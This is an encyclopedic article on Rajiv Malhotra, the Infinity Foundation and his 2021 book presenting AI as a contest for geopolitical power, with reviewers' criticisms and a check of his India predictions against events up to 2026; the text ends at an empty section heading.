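# Rajiv Malhotra and the Infinity Foundation on Artificial Intelligence and Geopolitical Power

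## Malhotra and the Infinity Foundation before the AI book, 1995 to 2020

Rajiv Malhotra (born 1950) is an Indian-American author, speaker and former technology entrepreneur who lives in New Jersey. Since the mid-1990s he has run the Infinity Foundation, a private non-profit in Princeton that studies and promotes Indian civilization. In his books he argues that Western scholars, churches and foundations misdescribe India and deepen its internal divisions. In 2021 he applied that argument to technology in a book that presents artificial intelligence as a contest between nations and civilizations.

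According to *Rajiv Malhotra*, a University of Delhi alumni profile, he studied physics at St Stephen's College in Delhi and then computer science at Syracuse University in New York State. According to his website, he specialised in AI in the 1970s, worked for American corporations, founded IT companies in more than 20 countries, and gave up all for-profit work in the early 1990s. Accounts differ slightly on the number of companies and countries. He has recalled that his old friends were embarrassed by the change and wondered whether he was having a midlife crisis.

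Sources disagree on whether Malhotra started the Infinity Foundation in 1994 or 1995. According to its history page, a private endowment created it in 1994. The foundation celebrated its thirtieth anniversary in April 2025, and that month the US congressman Shri Thanedar (2025) told the House that Malhotra had established it "thirty years ago". Malhotra told supporters in March 2025 that it had "just turned 30", which would fit a start in late 1994 or early 1995. The legal creation in 1994 is the firmer date, but the foundation counts its anniversaries from 1995.

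### From grants to books and videos

At first the Infinity Foundation gave grants, which it divided into "compassion" and "wisdom". An older version of its home page listed food banks, the American Red Cross and groups helping people with AIDS under compassion, and East-West dialogue and the study of Indian civilization under wisdom. The foundation was a non-operating one for tax purposes, so the recipients did the work. In December 1997 the US tax authority approved a wider mission, which let it pay individuals for travel, study or making a product. Its university grants helped fund a visiting professorship in Indic studies at Harvard, yoga and Hindi classes at Rutgers, and a Columbia project to translate the Tengyur, a collection of Tibetan Buddhist texts. The foundation says it has made more than 400 grants. It also sponsored a 14-volume history of Indian science and technology, modelled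 on Joseph Needham's series about China.

Malhotra came to think this money was working against him. In a 2003 essay for the Indian news site Rediff, he wrote that professors were leading Indian-American donors "down the garden path" by using their gifts to assemble scholars hostile to India's interests. Hari Kiran Vadlamani, a fellow entrepreneur and supporter, says more bluntly in the foundation's anniversary record (Infinity Foundation, 2025) that Malhotra found the scholars he funded were not up to his standards, and so became a scholar himself. Today the foundation says on its home page that it spreads its own research through "books, videos and public events".

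Tax filings gathered in ProPublica's *The Infinity Foundation Inc* show that the foundation spent about $259,000 in the year to June 2012 and $505,000 in the year to June 2020. Yearly contributions rose from about $62,000 to $348,000 over the same period. In both 2019 and 2020 the best-paid person listed was a video production manager, who earned roughly $67,000. Malhotra drew about $8,000. These are small sums for an organisation that describes itself as a leading think tank, and they suggest that its influence has come mostly from Malhotra's writing and speaking.

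### The ideas he later applied to AI

Malhotra's book *Being Different* (2011) criticizes what he calls Western universalism, the habit of treating Western history and ideas as the standard for all humanity. His main example is the concept of religion. He argues that scholars model it on Christianity, in which God reveals a message through particular people at particular moments and the faith depends on those events having happened. He calls such religions "history-centric". In his view, Buddhism is different because the Buddha claimed only to have discovered a reality that was always there, and his teachings would work just as well if every record of his life were lost. Asking which historical events Buddhists must believe in is therefore the wrong way to study Buddhism.

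The philosopher Samir Chopra (2014), in *SN Balagangadhara and Rajiv Malhotra on Reversing the Gaze*, credits Malhotra with some useful distinctions of this sort but objects that the comparison is lopsided. Malhotra counts every Indian school of thought as part of the dharmic traditions (his term for the family that includes Hinduism, Buddhism, Jainism and Sikhism), but reduces Western philosophy to its most positivist strand and leaves out idealism and pragmatism. Chopra also asks how Malhotra can explain Indian philosophy to the West at all if, as Malhotra holds, key Sanskrit terms have no English equivalent.

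The term "Breaking India forces" comes from another 2011 book, *Breaking India*. Malhotra uses it for foreign and domestic groups that he says exploit India's caste, regional and religious divisions. He names Islamic radicals linked to Pakistan, Maoists whom China supports through intermediaries, and Western institutions that, in the name of human rights, encourage separate identities among Dravidians (south Indians) and Dalits (the people at the bottom of the caste order, once called untouchables). Most of the book concerns the Western institutions, such as churches, universities, think tanks and foundations, which he says turn real social grievances into separatism.

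Malhotra explains in business terms how ideas about India spread. Krishnan Ramaswamy, a scientist who has worked with him, recalls Malhotra telling him that newspapers are only the retailers of these ideas, and that the schools and colleges that train journalists are the wholesalers. Universities, in his account, do the research and manufacturing. They send fieldworkers to India to gather data, build a narrative from it abroad, and put the result into textbooks. In this model, India supplies the raw material for a product that outsiders own. Malhotra later made a similar complaint about Indian data and foreign AI companies.

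Purva paksha is a much older idea from classical Indian debate, in which a speaker had to set out the opponent's position and reasoning before giving an answer, called the uttara paksha. Malhotra compares the practice to reverse-engineering the opponent's "algorithm" and then writing a better one. *The Battle for Sanskrit* (2016) is his fullest attempt at it. The book sets out how the American Sanskritist Sheldon Pollock reads Sanskrit texts, partly as documents of social power, and then argues for reading them as a living sacred tradition. Malhotra also used the idea to oppose a programme linking Columbia University with the monastery at Sringeri in south India, for which donors had raised some $4 million. He argued that nobody had done a purva paksha of Columbia, and by his own account he persuaded the head of the monastery to cancel the programme. He wants to train others to argue this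 way, and calls them "intellectual kshatriyas", after the Sanskrit word for the warrior class.

### How scholars judged the work

The academic criticism of these books deals with religion and Indian history, not AI. It is relevant to the 2021 book only as evidence of how far readers can trust Malhotra's sourcing.

Even Malhotra's opponents acknowledge his influence. *A Place at the Multicultural Table*, the sociologist Prema Kurien's 2007 study of how Hindu American organisations present their religion to the wider public, placed him at the forefront of their effort to challenge Eurocentrism in universities. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum was much harsher that year, finding in his polemics a "disregard for the usual canons of argument and scholarship" (quoted in Chopra). She was referring to his attacks on Wendy Doniger, a historian of religion at Chicago, and on scholars close to her who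 interpreted Hindu myths using Freudian theory. Malhotra argued that scholars may criticise another community's religion but should not define it.

In 2012 a panel at the American Academy of Religion, the main professional body for scholars of religion, discussed *Being Different*. Jonathan Edelmann, whose talk became Embodied Philosophy's *Becoming Different*, was "very glad to see" a critique of the West from a dharmic standpoint. But he thought that purva paksha requires debaters to be trained in a particular school and to speak from within it, and that Malhotra did not meet either requirement. Brian Pennington, a historian of Hinduism, called the work ahistorical and complained that it turned both Christianity and the Indian traditions into "mere cartoons". When reviewers accused Malhotra of flattening the differences among Indian traditions, he replied that he had never called them the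 same and claimed only that they share a belief in an underlying "integral unity". That answers Pennington's complaint about the Indian traditions but not the one about Christianity. Chopra found a crude caricature of the West on Malhotra's own website, in a "knowledge byte" that described cultures of desert origin as infertile in mind and spread by looting.

The most damaging criticism of Malhotra's use of purva paksha comes from Anantanand Rambachan, a Hindu theologian at Saint Olaf College in Minnesota. In *Indra's Net* (2014), his defence of Hinduism as a single coherent philosophy, Malhotra devotes a chapter to Rambachan and accuses him of fragmenting the tradition. Rambachan replied in the magazine Open in 2015 that Malhotra "attributes arguments to me that I have never made in any publication", and that in many cases he had argued the opposite. Malhotra and his supporters repeatedly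 called for a public debate, but Rambachan refused, saying he could not defend conclusions he did not hold. If Rambachan is right, this is a serious fault by Malhotra's own standards, because purva paksha is meant to present opponents' views in a way they would recognise.

In *America's Vedanta wars*, Richard Fox Young examined how Malhotra linked Rambachan to Paul Hacker, a German Catholic scholar who had argued that modern Hinduism broke with the older tradition. Malhotra made the link largely through Rambachan's doctoral supervisor, and Rambachan denied any such debt. Young called the reasoning circular and Malhotra an "inveterate conspiracy theorist who assumes what he must prove". The language is heated, but the weakness is real, because a chain of associations shows only that influence was possible. The same caution applies wherever Malhotra infers a common purpose from shared funding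 or training.

### The plagiarism dispute of 2015

In July 2015 Young, who taught at Princeton Theological Seminary, posted on Twitter passages from *Breaking India* and *Indra's Net* that he said Malhotra had taken from other writers. The columnist Mihir Sharma (2015) wrote in *The Rajiv Malhotra issue is a cautionary tale for publishers* that in some cases Malhotra appeared to have lifted whole passages without sufficient attribution, above all from Andrew Nicholson's *Unifying Hinduism* (2010). Young said in The Caravan's *Time for a "Diagnostic Test" on Rajiv Malhotra's Books* that he had read Malhotra closely because he found his ideology "odious", but readers can compare the passages regardless of his motive.

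Nicholson then responded in a statement posted by his Indian publisher (Permanent Black, *Unifying Hinduism*, 2015). He called his book "extensively plagiarised" and said the distortion of his views upset him even more. HuffPost's *The Rajiv Malhotra Controversy and the Connection to Hindu Studies* pointed out that he gave only one specific instance, a pair of sentences on page 163 of *Indra's Net*. Nicholson had written that the challenge for Vijnanabhikshu, a sixteenth-century philosopher, was to show that his complementary model was superior to models emphasising "conflict and contradiction", and had praised his "philosophical and interpretive ingenuity". Malhotra's sentences make the same two points in nearly the same words, but about Vivekananda, the monk who brought Hindu philosophy to Western audiences in the 1890s. The example supports both of Nicholson's complaints, because it reuses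 much of his wording to make a claim he did not make.

Malhotra replied in *Dear Andrew Nicholson* that he had cited the book explicitly 30 times and so could have had no ill intention. He said that he owed attribution only for passages where he cited Nicholson's work, not for those that gave his own perspective. His second reply, *Nicholson's Untruths*, listed the references, most of them between pages 157 and 170 and in the endnotes. His copy-editor, Thom Loree (2015), also defended him in *Statement by the editor of Indra's Net, based in Toronto, Canada*, but conceded that in several places the references to Nicholson were "implicit, as opposed to explicit".

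Malhotra cited the book thirty times, which is good evidence that he was not hiding his debt to it. But the citations do not show which sentences are Nicholson's, and a reader of page 163 could not have told. It seems most likely to me that Malhotra carelessly borrowed that passage from a source he openly named.

The Belgian Indologist Koenraad Elst (2015), in *Malhotra and plagiarism*, told colleagues that Malhotra, with his publisher's agreement, had responded by removing Nicholson from the book and replacing him with Indian authors. Malhotra said that Nicholson had himself borrowed from Indian sources without giving them proper weight. The revised edition of 2016 also clarifies a disagreement that the first had blurred. In Nicholson's view, thinkers assembled Hindu unity over time, whereas Malhotra believes it was there from the Vedas, the oldest Hindu scriptures, onwards. Elst broadly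 sympathises with Malhotra, but thought he "had no option but to be impeccable" because he had so many enemies.

### Politics, and the return to AI

Critics usually place Malhotra on the Hindu right. Several describe him as a proponent of Hindutva, the political ideology that defines Indian nationhood by Hindu identity and culture. Young traces his "Hindu Grand Narrative" to V. D. Savarkar and M. S. Golwalkar, two of Hindutva's founding thinkers. "Hindu nationalist" is the other common label, and Rohit Chopra (2015) used it in the title of *Why the Hindu nationalist is a shoddy scholar*, though he had read only extracts and some articles. Samir Chopra is more careful. He finds that Malhotra's analysis sometimes aligns with Hindutva, and adds that alignment alone cannot refute an argument.

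Malhotra describes himself as a physicist turned computer scientist turned scholar of dharma. His foundation says it seeks a dialogue beyond "the right vs. the left", but his alliances lean to the right. Ajit Doval, later India's national security adviser, was keen to launch *Breaking India* at the Delhi think tank he then led, and Malhotra counts leaders of the RSS, the main Hindu nationalist volunteer organisation, among his supporters.

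His interest in world power also predates the AI book. On his website he describes China, "Pan-Islam" and the West as three civilizations competing for leadership as resources grow scarcer, with India's part still undecided. AI gave him a new area in which to examine that contest and a reason to return to his first profession. In an interview with Abhivardhan and Bhattacharyya, published as *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Power* in the journal of the Indian Society of Artificial Intelligence and Law, he recalled studying AI "nearly 50 years ago", when the field was very basic, and setting it aside for the humanities. About five years before the book, or around 2016, he decided to update his knowledge because he felt he was falling behind.

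Malhotra estimated that India was about 10 years behind China and the United States, and that its large trained workforce did mostly low-level work and created intellectual property for other countries. He was dissatisfied with India's data protection policies and thought the government was not fully aware of the threat that foreign AI posed to national security.

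## The 2021 book: AI as a contest between nations and civilizations

Malhotra wrote *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Power: 5 Battlegrounds* for general readers. The Indian publisher Rupa released the 520-page book on 25 December 2020, according to Malhotra's page about it, *AI & The Future of Power*. Most reviews followed in early 2021. The first part, "Algorithm versus Being", opens with an overview of the technology, followed by a chapter each on jobs, world power, human agency and the self. The second part applies those themes to India, his fifth battleground.

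Malhotra uses "battleground" to mean an area where AI upsets a balance between parties with opposed interests, such as employers and workers, or platform companies and their users. He expects a period of chaos before a new balance forms. At a panel on the book, which Banerjea summarised in *Tech Leaders Discussion on Rajiv Malhotra's AI Book*, Malhotra guessed that this might take 25 to 50 years and that the unrest could turn violent.

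### What he counts as AI

Malhotra uses "artificial intelligence" to mean much more than software that learns or reasons. In a 2021 article for Indian Defence Review, reproduced on his website, he includes quantum computing, semiconductors, nanotechnology, robotics, aerospace and 5G, because AI speeds up their development and ties them together. This broad definition suits a book about power, since a government that wants to compete in AI needs chips and networks as well as programs. It also makes some of his claims hard to test, because almost any Chinese or American advance in electronics counts as an advance in AI.

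A technology columnist for Forbes, whose review Rajiv Malhotra's website reprints without a byline, thought the opening chapter too narrow. The columnist complained that Malhotra equates AI with deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) and calls big data a "foundational concept of AI". The columnist answered that big data is only a lot of data, and that developers train more focused systems on much less. Both corrections are fair, but they barely weaken the argument, because the platforms that worry Malhotra do rely on deep learning and enormous data sets. The columnist excused the first point for roughly that reason.

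Malhotra calls his approach "neither haloed by utopian fantasy nor dipped in gloom". He welcomes AI in farming, surgery and energy, but objects when companies use it to study and steer people. *Delving deep into potential of Artificial Intelligence*, a review in The Hans India, also distinguishes him from both enthusiasts and people who expect "evil robots" to take over. But his imagery is gloomier than his description of his approach. He compares AI to a mostly hidden iceberg, modern civilization to the Titanic, and optimistic public thinkers to the band that kept playing.

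Malhotra says little about AI systems escaping human control, the danger that most concerns many AI safety researchers. The long extracts published as *The 5 Battlegrounds* on his website contain no such scenario. In his account, machines come to run people's lives only because people hand over their decisions in return for comfort, and a small group of owners still controls the machines. Arun Teja Polcumpally (2021), then a doctoral researcher at the Jindal School of International Affairs, reports in *Book Review* that Malhotra grants AI systems intelligence but not consciousness or selfhood. That may explain why he does not treat them as rivals with aims of their own. But a lack of consciousness would not remove the danger, because a system could pursue a goal its owners never intended without being conscious.

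In his interview with Abhivardhan and Bhattacharyya, Malhotra discussed artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. He said it was "not as far away as many people might think" and would arrive gradually. But he was more concerned about useful near-term technology that companies were closing off from the public. He also noted that a learning system keeps changing as it takes in data, so an explanation of how it works today may be wrong tomorrow. He raised this as a problem of legal liability and did not ask whether anyone could stop such a system.

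### Jobs and wealth

Economists often answer fears about automation with the story of the Luddites, the British textile workers who destroyed power looms during the Industrial Revolution. Malhotra fairly presents their argument that machines reduced the number of workers in one trade, but the surplus workers moved into others. Cheaper goods then raised living standards, so the Luddites' descendants were better off even though the Luddites themselves suffered.

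He thinks AI will break this pattern, mainly because it is spreading so quickly. Farming took generations to mechanise, so middle-aged labourers could stay on the land while their children went to the factories. He cites a forecast by the consultancy Bain & Company that automation will displace workers two to three times faster than in earlier shifts out of farming and manufacturing. Many people would lose their jobs in mid-career, "too young to retire but too old to retrain easily".

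To illustrate the speed, Malhotra notes that the telephone took 75 years to reach 50 million users and the mobile phone only 12. This is weak evidence about jobs because it shows how fast people buy a device, whereas an employer who replaces staff with software also has to reorganise the work.

His other reasons are better. Earlier machines couldn't do work that required judgement, intuition or creativity, so displaced workers could move into it, but AI is now starting to do that work too. The new jobs also tend to appear where the AI industry is, often far from the places that lost the old ones. Here he draws on an Oxford Economics report that found industrial automation tends to widen regional inequality within rich countries.

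Malhotra concludes that society will have to acknowledge an "unemployable class". He expects the middle class to shrink or almost vanish, with a shortage of skilled people at the top and a surplus of obsolete workers below. He also expects the owners of the technology to collect most of the gains, and he regards taxing the rich to support the unemployed as idealistic. On his page for the book, he asks whether depopulation will eventually become unavoidable, which goes far beyond what the employment evidence supports.

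The Forbes columnist considered the chapters on jobs and world power the best thought out, but admitted a bias, having long argued that AI would destroy far more jobs than it created. Polcumpally, by contrast, called the jobs analysis biased and predicted new occupations such as "human interactors" and "explorer companions". Malhotra had already accepted that AI could create such jobs, but argued that there would be too few. Polcumpally doesn't estimate how many there would be, so his objection doesn't answer that argument.

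### Digital colonies and the East India Company

The book's geopolitical argument centres on its second battleground. Malhotra warns that many countries will become digital colonies, losing power over their economies and public opinion because foreigners control their data, platforms and AI systems.

Malhotra argues that economies of scale favour the countries that already lead in AI. Those with the most data, the biggest budgets and the longest experience build the best systems, then invest the profits in extending their lead. Latecomers fall further behind and eventually give up. Automation also removes the one advantage poor countries used to have, cheap labour. As evidence, he cites a 2019 United Nations report on the digital economy, according to which the United States and China held at least 75 percent of the cloud computing market and 90 percent of the market value of the world's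 70 largest digital platforms.

Those numbers are good evidence of concentration, but not of Malhotra's claim that the gap is "practically impossible to close". China's history counts against that claim. By his own account, China was deeply poor at the end of the Second World War and then caught up through long-term planning, heavy investment and the exclusion of foreign platforms. His argument requires China to be both a colonizer that nobody can catch and a latecomer that others can copy. Both can be true only if catching up became practically impossible after China had done it, and he does not show that it did.

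Malhotra compares China's use of AI to Britain's use of the Industrial Revolution, and China's roads, railways and seaports abroad to Roman roads. He cites a forecast that AI will add $16 trillion to the world economy by 2030, of which China hopes to take about $7 trillion and North America may get $3.7 trillion. He expects China and the United States to compete for satellite states as European empires once did.

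Trade between an AI power and a digital colony resembles older colonial trade because raw data leaves the poor country for free and returns as a product that its people must buy. Malhotra's clearest example is an agreement in which CloudWalk, a Chinese facial recognition company, gave Zimbabwe's government surveillance technology in exchange for facial data on Zimbabwean citizens. He calls this data a potentially powerful political weapon.

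In his essay for AI and Faith, *A Dharma Perspective on Artificial Intelligence*, Malhotra suggests a remedy modelled on the protection of medicinal plants. For decades, drug companies patented products derived from plants in India, Africa and Latin America, until international rules gave the source countries some protection. He wants similar protection for data. According to Polcumpally, who agrees with the idea, Malhotra also proposes in the book to make data the intellectual property of the individual. These two remedies can conflict. Zimbabwe's government agreed to the exchange, so a national right over data would have allowed it, while an individual right would have required the consent of the people whose faces the company collected.

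Malhotra's main historical model is the East India Company. English merchants founded it in 1600 to trade with Asia, and over the next 250 years it began collecting taxes, running courts and commanding armies in India. Malhotra thinks today's technology giants are similarly private companies taking on the powers of a state with local help. Ajit Balakrishnan's review for Business Standard, *The threats of 'Western Universalism'* (2021), quotes him on the "myopic and selfish" Indian leaders who helped the company build its empire. He sees their modern counterparts as officials who give data away and entrepreneurs who sell promising start-ups to foreign giants. He writes that inviting these companies in is like welcoming the East India Company back "with hugs and gratitude".

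Malhotra acknowledges that technology companies have no flag and no military power, "at least not directly", but this difference from the East India Company matters more than he allows. The Company could collect taxes because it had an army, whereas a government can ban an app by decree, as India had recently done with several Chinese ones. The comparison helps explain how a country gradually becomes dependent through many separate deals that each benefit somebody local, but it is less useful for explaining why the country could not later get out.

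The best challenge to the digital colony argument came from M. Vidyasagar, a former director of the Indian defence ministry's AI research centre, at the panel that Banerjea summarised. He said that AI tools were open source, so Indians would keep access to them. Malhotra replied that IBM's Watson was not open source and that OpenAI had licensed GPT-3, its 2020 language model, exclusively to Microsoft. Others could use such systems for a fee, but the owners would stay "in the driver's seat". He called this "technology imperialism". Shailesh Kumar, chief data scientist at the telecom company Reliance Jio, added that Google could safely give away TensorFlow, its software for building AI models, because nobody else had Google's data.

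That is a reasonable answer about 2021, but it depends on free models staying well behind closed ones, which can change from year to year. A country that can download a strong model and run it on its own machines is less dependent than one that must rent access, even if foreigners trained the model and made the chips.

### A figure about Google that does not add up

Malhotra also argues that some private companies may soon be more powerful than many states. The Forbes columnist illustrates this by quoting the book's claim that Google received over 10,000 US government requests for private user information in one year and "decided to comply 93 times". The columnist asks what chance smaller nations have if Google ignores the United States.

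The published figures are very different. Google releases them in six-month batches, as its *More transparency into government requests* explains, so a yearly total requires two reports. Nextgov's *Government Requests for Google User Data Rise* (2012) gives 5,950 American requests for the first half of 2011 and 6,321 for the second, or 12,271 in all. It also reports that Google complied fully or partly with 93 percent of them. eWeek gives the same rate for 2011 and 94 percent for 2010.

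If the 93 percent rate held throughout 2011, Google complied about 11,400 times. Complying 93 times would have meant granting fewer than one request in a hundred. The twelve months to June 2011 also fit the description "over 10,000". Thomas Claburn's *Google Says Government Requests For Data Rising* (2011) gives 4,601 requests for the second half of 2010, and the 5,950 in the first half of 2011 bring the total to 10,551. Compliance later fell, but it stayed far above the level in the quotation. AFP's *Government data requests up 10 percent* (2016) reports that Google's then-latest report listed 14,169 American requests and that Google supplied data in 79 percent of cases.

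Somebody almost certainly mistook a percentage for a count. The columnist puts the sentence in quotation marks, which suggests the mistake is in the book, but it could also be a copying error in the review. *Reviews & Media Coverage* on Malhotra's website lists 22 reviews, extracts and articles from the first half of 2021, including one academic review in the Indian journal Current Science, but no correction or reply to a reviewer.

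The correct figure shows that Google usually gave the American government at least some of what it asked for. According to Nextgov, Google complied with a larger share of requests from the United States than from any other country. This makes Google look less like a company that defies states, and it gives some support to Malhotra's other claim, that data held by American companies adds to the power of the United States.

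### Platforms and the loss of agency

Malhotra turns from power over countries to power over individual users. Digital services seem free because advertisers pay for them in order to change users' behaviour. In his account, a company first records a person's choices and builds a model of how that person is likely to respond. It uses the model to win trust, offers harmless suggestions and then more intimate ones, and provides a mechanical substitute for companionship. Finally, it steers the person towards whatever its developers want.

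One of his examples is the pop-up message. A machine learning system records which messages distract a particular reader, tries others, and stores the results. Over time the company builds a map of that person's weaknesses, which might be flattery, pornography or a certain kind of conspiracy theory. Malhotra draws here on Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* and describes the transfer of data from the public to the digital giants as theft. Goodreads' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Power Quotes*, a collection of passages chosen by readers, includes a long quotation from her on the "hoax" of free services.

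Malhotra concludes that people are surrendering their agency, the ability to choose for themselves, in return for convenience and pleasure. He calls the resulting loss of memory, attention and judgement "moronization", and its contented victims "happy morons". He says users treat Google as a devata, or deity, and take pride in mastering the rituals that make it answer. The Forbes columnist thought the phrase "digital slavery" went a bit far, but that Malhotra described the danger of a few people manipulating many well.

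Malhotra is persuasive about the business model but much less so about its effects. Companies can profit by shifting a small percentage of purchases without anyone losing their free will. In the passage introducing moronization, as printed on his website, he cites no measurement of declining memory or attention. To convince doubters, he says that the Russians hacked the 2016 American election using Facebook and the British firm Cambridge Analytica. This conflates a Russian propaganda campaign with the work of a consultancy for American candidates, and neither case shows how many votes changed. He also says that people who are told they are giving up control of their minds usually dismiss it as a conspiracy theory, which comes close to treating their disbelief as a symptom of that loss of control.

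His point about groups is stronger. He calls anonymizing data "an exercise in futility" because a company that removes every name can still learn the habits of a region or community. Polcumpally found this convincing. The argument also connects individual psychology with world power, since anyone who knows what angers each community in a country can set those communities against one another. Malhotra compares this to the British policy of divide and rule.

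### "Algorithm and being"

Malhotra writes that many technologists regard living things as collections of algorithms. In their view, sensations, emotions and thoughts are physical processes, and the self is a convenient label for the whole. He argues that AI gives this view prestige by producing intelligent behaviour from machinery alone. He says AI has "helped biological materialism sneak in through the back door", and he calls the resulting "battle between algorithm and being" the real clash of civilizations.

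Malhotra explains the conflict by comparing materialism with Vedanta, a school of Hindu philosophy. Both break the ordinary self down into parts and find that the ego is less unified than it seems. The materialist stops there, while the Vedantin goes on to ask who is observing the parts and arrives at the Atman, a permanent and deeper Self.

Malhotra also accepts that AI systems are not conscious and that intelligence can exist without consciousness. If that is right, the success of AI is not evidence against the Atman and cannot refute Vedanta, so his claim has to be about culture. He fears that AI is turning people away from the movement for meditation and the study of consciousness that Hindu and Buddhist teachers built up in the West from the 1960s. This may be true, but he gives no evidence that the movement has declined.

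He also argues that AI, a product of humanism, is destroying the free will on which humanism rests. The liberal belief that people create their own meaning and should be free to choose encouraged the science that produced AI, and people now use AI to make their choices for them. The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari had made a similar case in *Homo Deus*, but Malhotra rejects his view of humans as algorithms. Malhotra expects a "crash of civilization" in which a small, artificially enhanced elite feeds and entertains everyone else.

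Malhotra connects this philosophy to geopolitics through pleasure. In the AI and Faith essay, he explains that the dharma traditions look for bliss within and advise people to give up the pleasures of the senses. Virtual reality, wearable devices and eventually implants encourage people to seek those pleasures instead, and other people own the supply. He writes that this produces "a two-tiered humanity: colonizers and colonized". He believes people anchored in dharma are harder to tempt, which would make spiritual discipline a form of national defence, but he offers no comparison of religious and non-religious users to support this.

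Malhotra also applies Hindu ideas about the body to the state. In his view, a nation has a physical body, made up of its territory, resources and economy, and a mental body, made up of its people's psychology, identity and spirituality. Job losses and foreign control of data harm the physical body, while manipulation and materialism harm the mental one. He therefore considers a chapter on the nature of the self relevant to a book about world power.

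Reviewers disagreed about the book's treatment of the self. The Forbes columnist thought the chapter on the self was the weakest, calling it "too metaphysical for my taste", and objected to the suggestion that people should keep belief systems that predate science. The reviewer in The Hans India thought the sections on agency and the self were the most important in the book. Readers who do not share Malhotra's view of consciousness can still accept his worry about dependence, because it does not rely on the idea of the Atman.

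Balakrishnan read the whole book as an extension of Malhotra's case against Western universalism. That reading fits Malhotra's argument that developers who train AI on Wikipedia and Western scholarship reproduce the biases of both. He gives the swastika as an example. A system trained on Western texts links it with Nazism and may block posts that show it, whereas training data from India would show it on shops, trucks and matchboxes as a sign of good luck. The example is a good one, but in the same essay he says that Indian scholars have never accepted the theory of an Aryan invasion and that no scientific evidence supports it. Many historians, including Indians, do accept a migration into India from the Eurasian steppe, and genetic research supports it, so training data that followed Malhotra's version would also be biased.

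Balakrishnan's reading fits the argument about world power less well. China is not Western, and in Malhotra's account it gains power over poorer countries through finance, infrastructure and surveillance technology. It does not need to persuade them that Chinese history is the standard for all humanity.

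## His claims about India's AI dependence and the record up to 2026

Malhotra thinks his other four battlegrounds all meet in India. Five of his claims about the country are specific enough to compare with later events.

- India is at least ten years behind China in AI, according to *India has disappointing level of AI development*, a news summary of the book on his website.
- Indian leaders have, out of ignorance, "routinely given away" the country's data to foreigners (from the same summary).
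- The Indian IT industry sells cheap labour and owns little of what it builds. He makes this case in extracts printed with *Why India Should Increase its AI Budget to Deter USA*.
- Poor education and unemployment leave India badly exposed to automation. Both pages carry this claim.
- Foreign-funded groups use AI and Indian data to stir up social conflict. The book says so, and he names some of them in a video that Manushi's *Has Artificial Intelligence endangered India?* describes.

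### Ten years behind: partly supported

Malhotra does not explain how he arrived at 10 years, and elsewhere in his interview with Abhivardhan and Bhattacharyya he puts the gap at 10 to 15 years.

One crude measure of India's lag is when each country first trained a language model with more than 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. OpenAI did so in 2020 with GPT-3, and a team led by Huawei followed in China in 2021. In India, the Bengaluru company Sarvam launched a model with 105 billion parameters in early 2026, according to Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). By this measure, India was about six years behind the United States and five behind China. Sarvam had newer methods, so its model is much more capable than GPT-3 was.

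The gap in resources is far wider. The IndiaAI Mission, the government's main programme, pays for computing power and Indian-made models. LatestLY's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) puts its funding at 10,300 crore rupees, a little over $1 billion. In July 2026 the minister Ashwini Vaishnaw told Parliament that the mission had chosen 20 proposals for Indian models and approved about 9.3 million GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) for 237 projects, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). OpenAI used more than 100,000 such chips to develop GPT-6 Astra, according to *India's AI opportunity lies beyond the race for bigger models* (Prabhu and Mathur, 2026). A cluster of that size would use 9.3 million GPU-hours in less than four days.

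Private money could change this. At the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026, Reliance Industries said it was ready to invest $110 billion in Indian AI infrastructure over seven years, according to ISAS, a South Asia institute in Singapore. That is close to a hundred times the mission's budget, but it is only a pledge, and data centres alone do not produce researchers. Suri (2025) listed talent, data and research as India's main gaps in *The Missing Pieces in India's AI Puzzle*.

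Malhotra is therefore right that India is well behind, but its lag behind China appears to be shorter than ten years. This assessment is based on dates and resources because parameter count is a poor measure of how well a model performs.

The other government-backed models are smaller or more specialised. BharatGen, a publicly funded project at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, builds models for Indian languages. Chariot-1, which the government launched in November 2026, covers English and ten Indian languages. According to Faisal (2026), in *India Unveils Chariot-1, Its First Homegrown Foundation Models for 11 Languages*, Chariot-1's largest version has 10.7 billion parameters and its smallest can run on a phone. The "first" in the title is wrong, because Sarvam's model came out months earlier.

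### Giving away the data: partly supported

Malhotra's main example is the Kumbh Mela, a Hindu pilgrimage that draws tens of millions of people. He says Yogi Adityanath, chief minister of Uttar Pradesh, let foreigners collect data there even after Malhotra went to warn him in person. He calls this "a serious blunder" because, in his view, the crowd is a sample of India's genetic, linguistic and economic diversity. The printed interview does not name the company involved or give the terms of its contract, so readers cannot tell what data it was allowed to keep.

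After the book came out, Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023. The government issued detailed rules in November 2025 that gave companies 18 months to meet most of their duties. The act requires consent for many uses of personal data and allows transfers abroad except to countries the government blocks. It exempts personal data that people have made public themselves, such as open social media posts, which AI developers are keen to collect. Because the act protects individuals, it does not address Malhotra's point about anonymous data on whole communities.

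His explanation, that leaders are ignorant, is weaker. In its February 2026 budget the government offered foreign companies a tax holiday until 2047 if they provide global cloud services from Indian data centres. The policy may turn out badly for India, but the government deliberately chose to give up tax revenue to get computing hardware located in the country.

### Selling labour: partly supported

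Malhotra compares Indian programmers to poor villagers from Bihar whom a contractor brings to Delhi to put up a building. The villagers earn more than they would at home and their parents are proud of them, but they never own a brick of the building. The contractor makes a quick profit, and when the job ends the workers have to look for new work.

He calls the software version of this "labour arbitrage". Indian firms hire programmers at Indian wages and bill foreign clients at a higher rate, but less than American programmers would cost. He sees three weaknesses. Wages have to stay low, which drives the best people abroad. Poorer countries can undercut India. And client countries can tighten their immigration rules whenever their workers complain.

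Malhotra is broadly right about ownership, since a client who commissions software normally owns it. He cites Halli Labs and Sigmoid Labs, both of which Google bought, as start-ups lost to large foreign companies. Sigmoid Labs was best known for a train-tracking app, so it is a poor example of lost AI talent. Sarvam and Chariot are now exceptions to the pattern.

His prediction that labour arbitrage would defeat itself has not come true so far. *Can India shake off the label of being 'shorted by AI'?* (Lan, 2026) cites Reserve Bank of India figures showing that software service exports rose 8.2 percent to $221.4 billion in the year to March 2026. The article appeared in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with no reason to flatter India, and argues that too much of this growth goes to shareholders and too little to preparing for AI.

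### Exposure to automation: untestable so far

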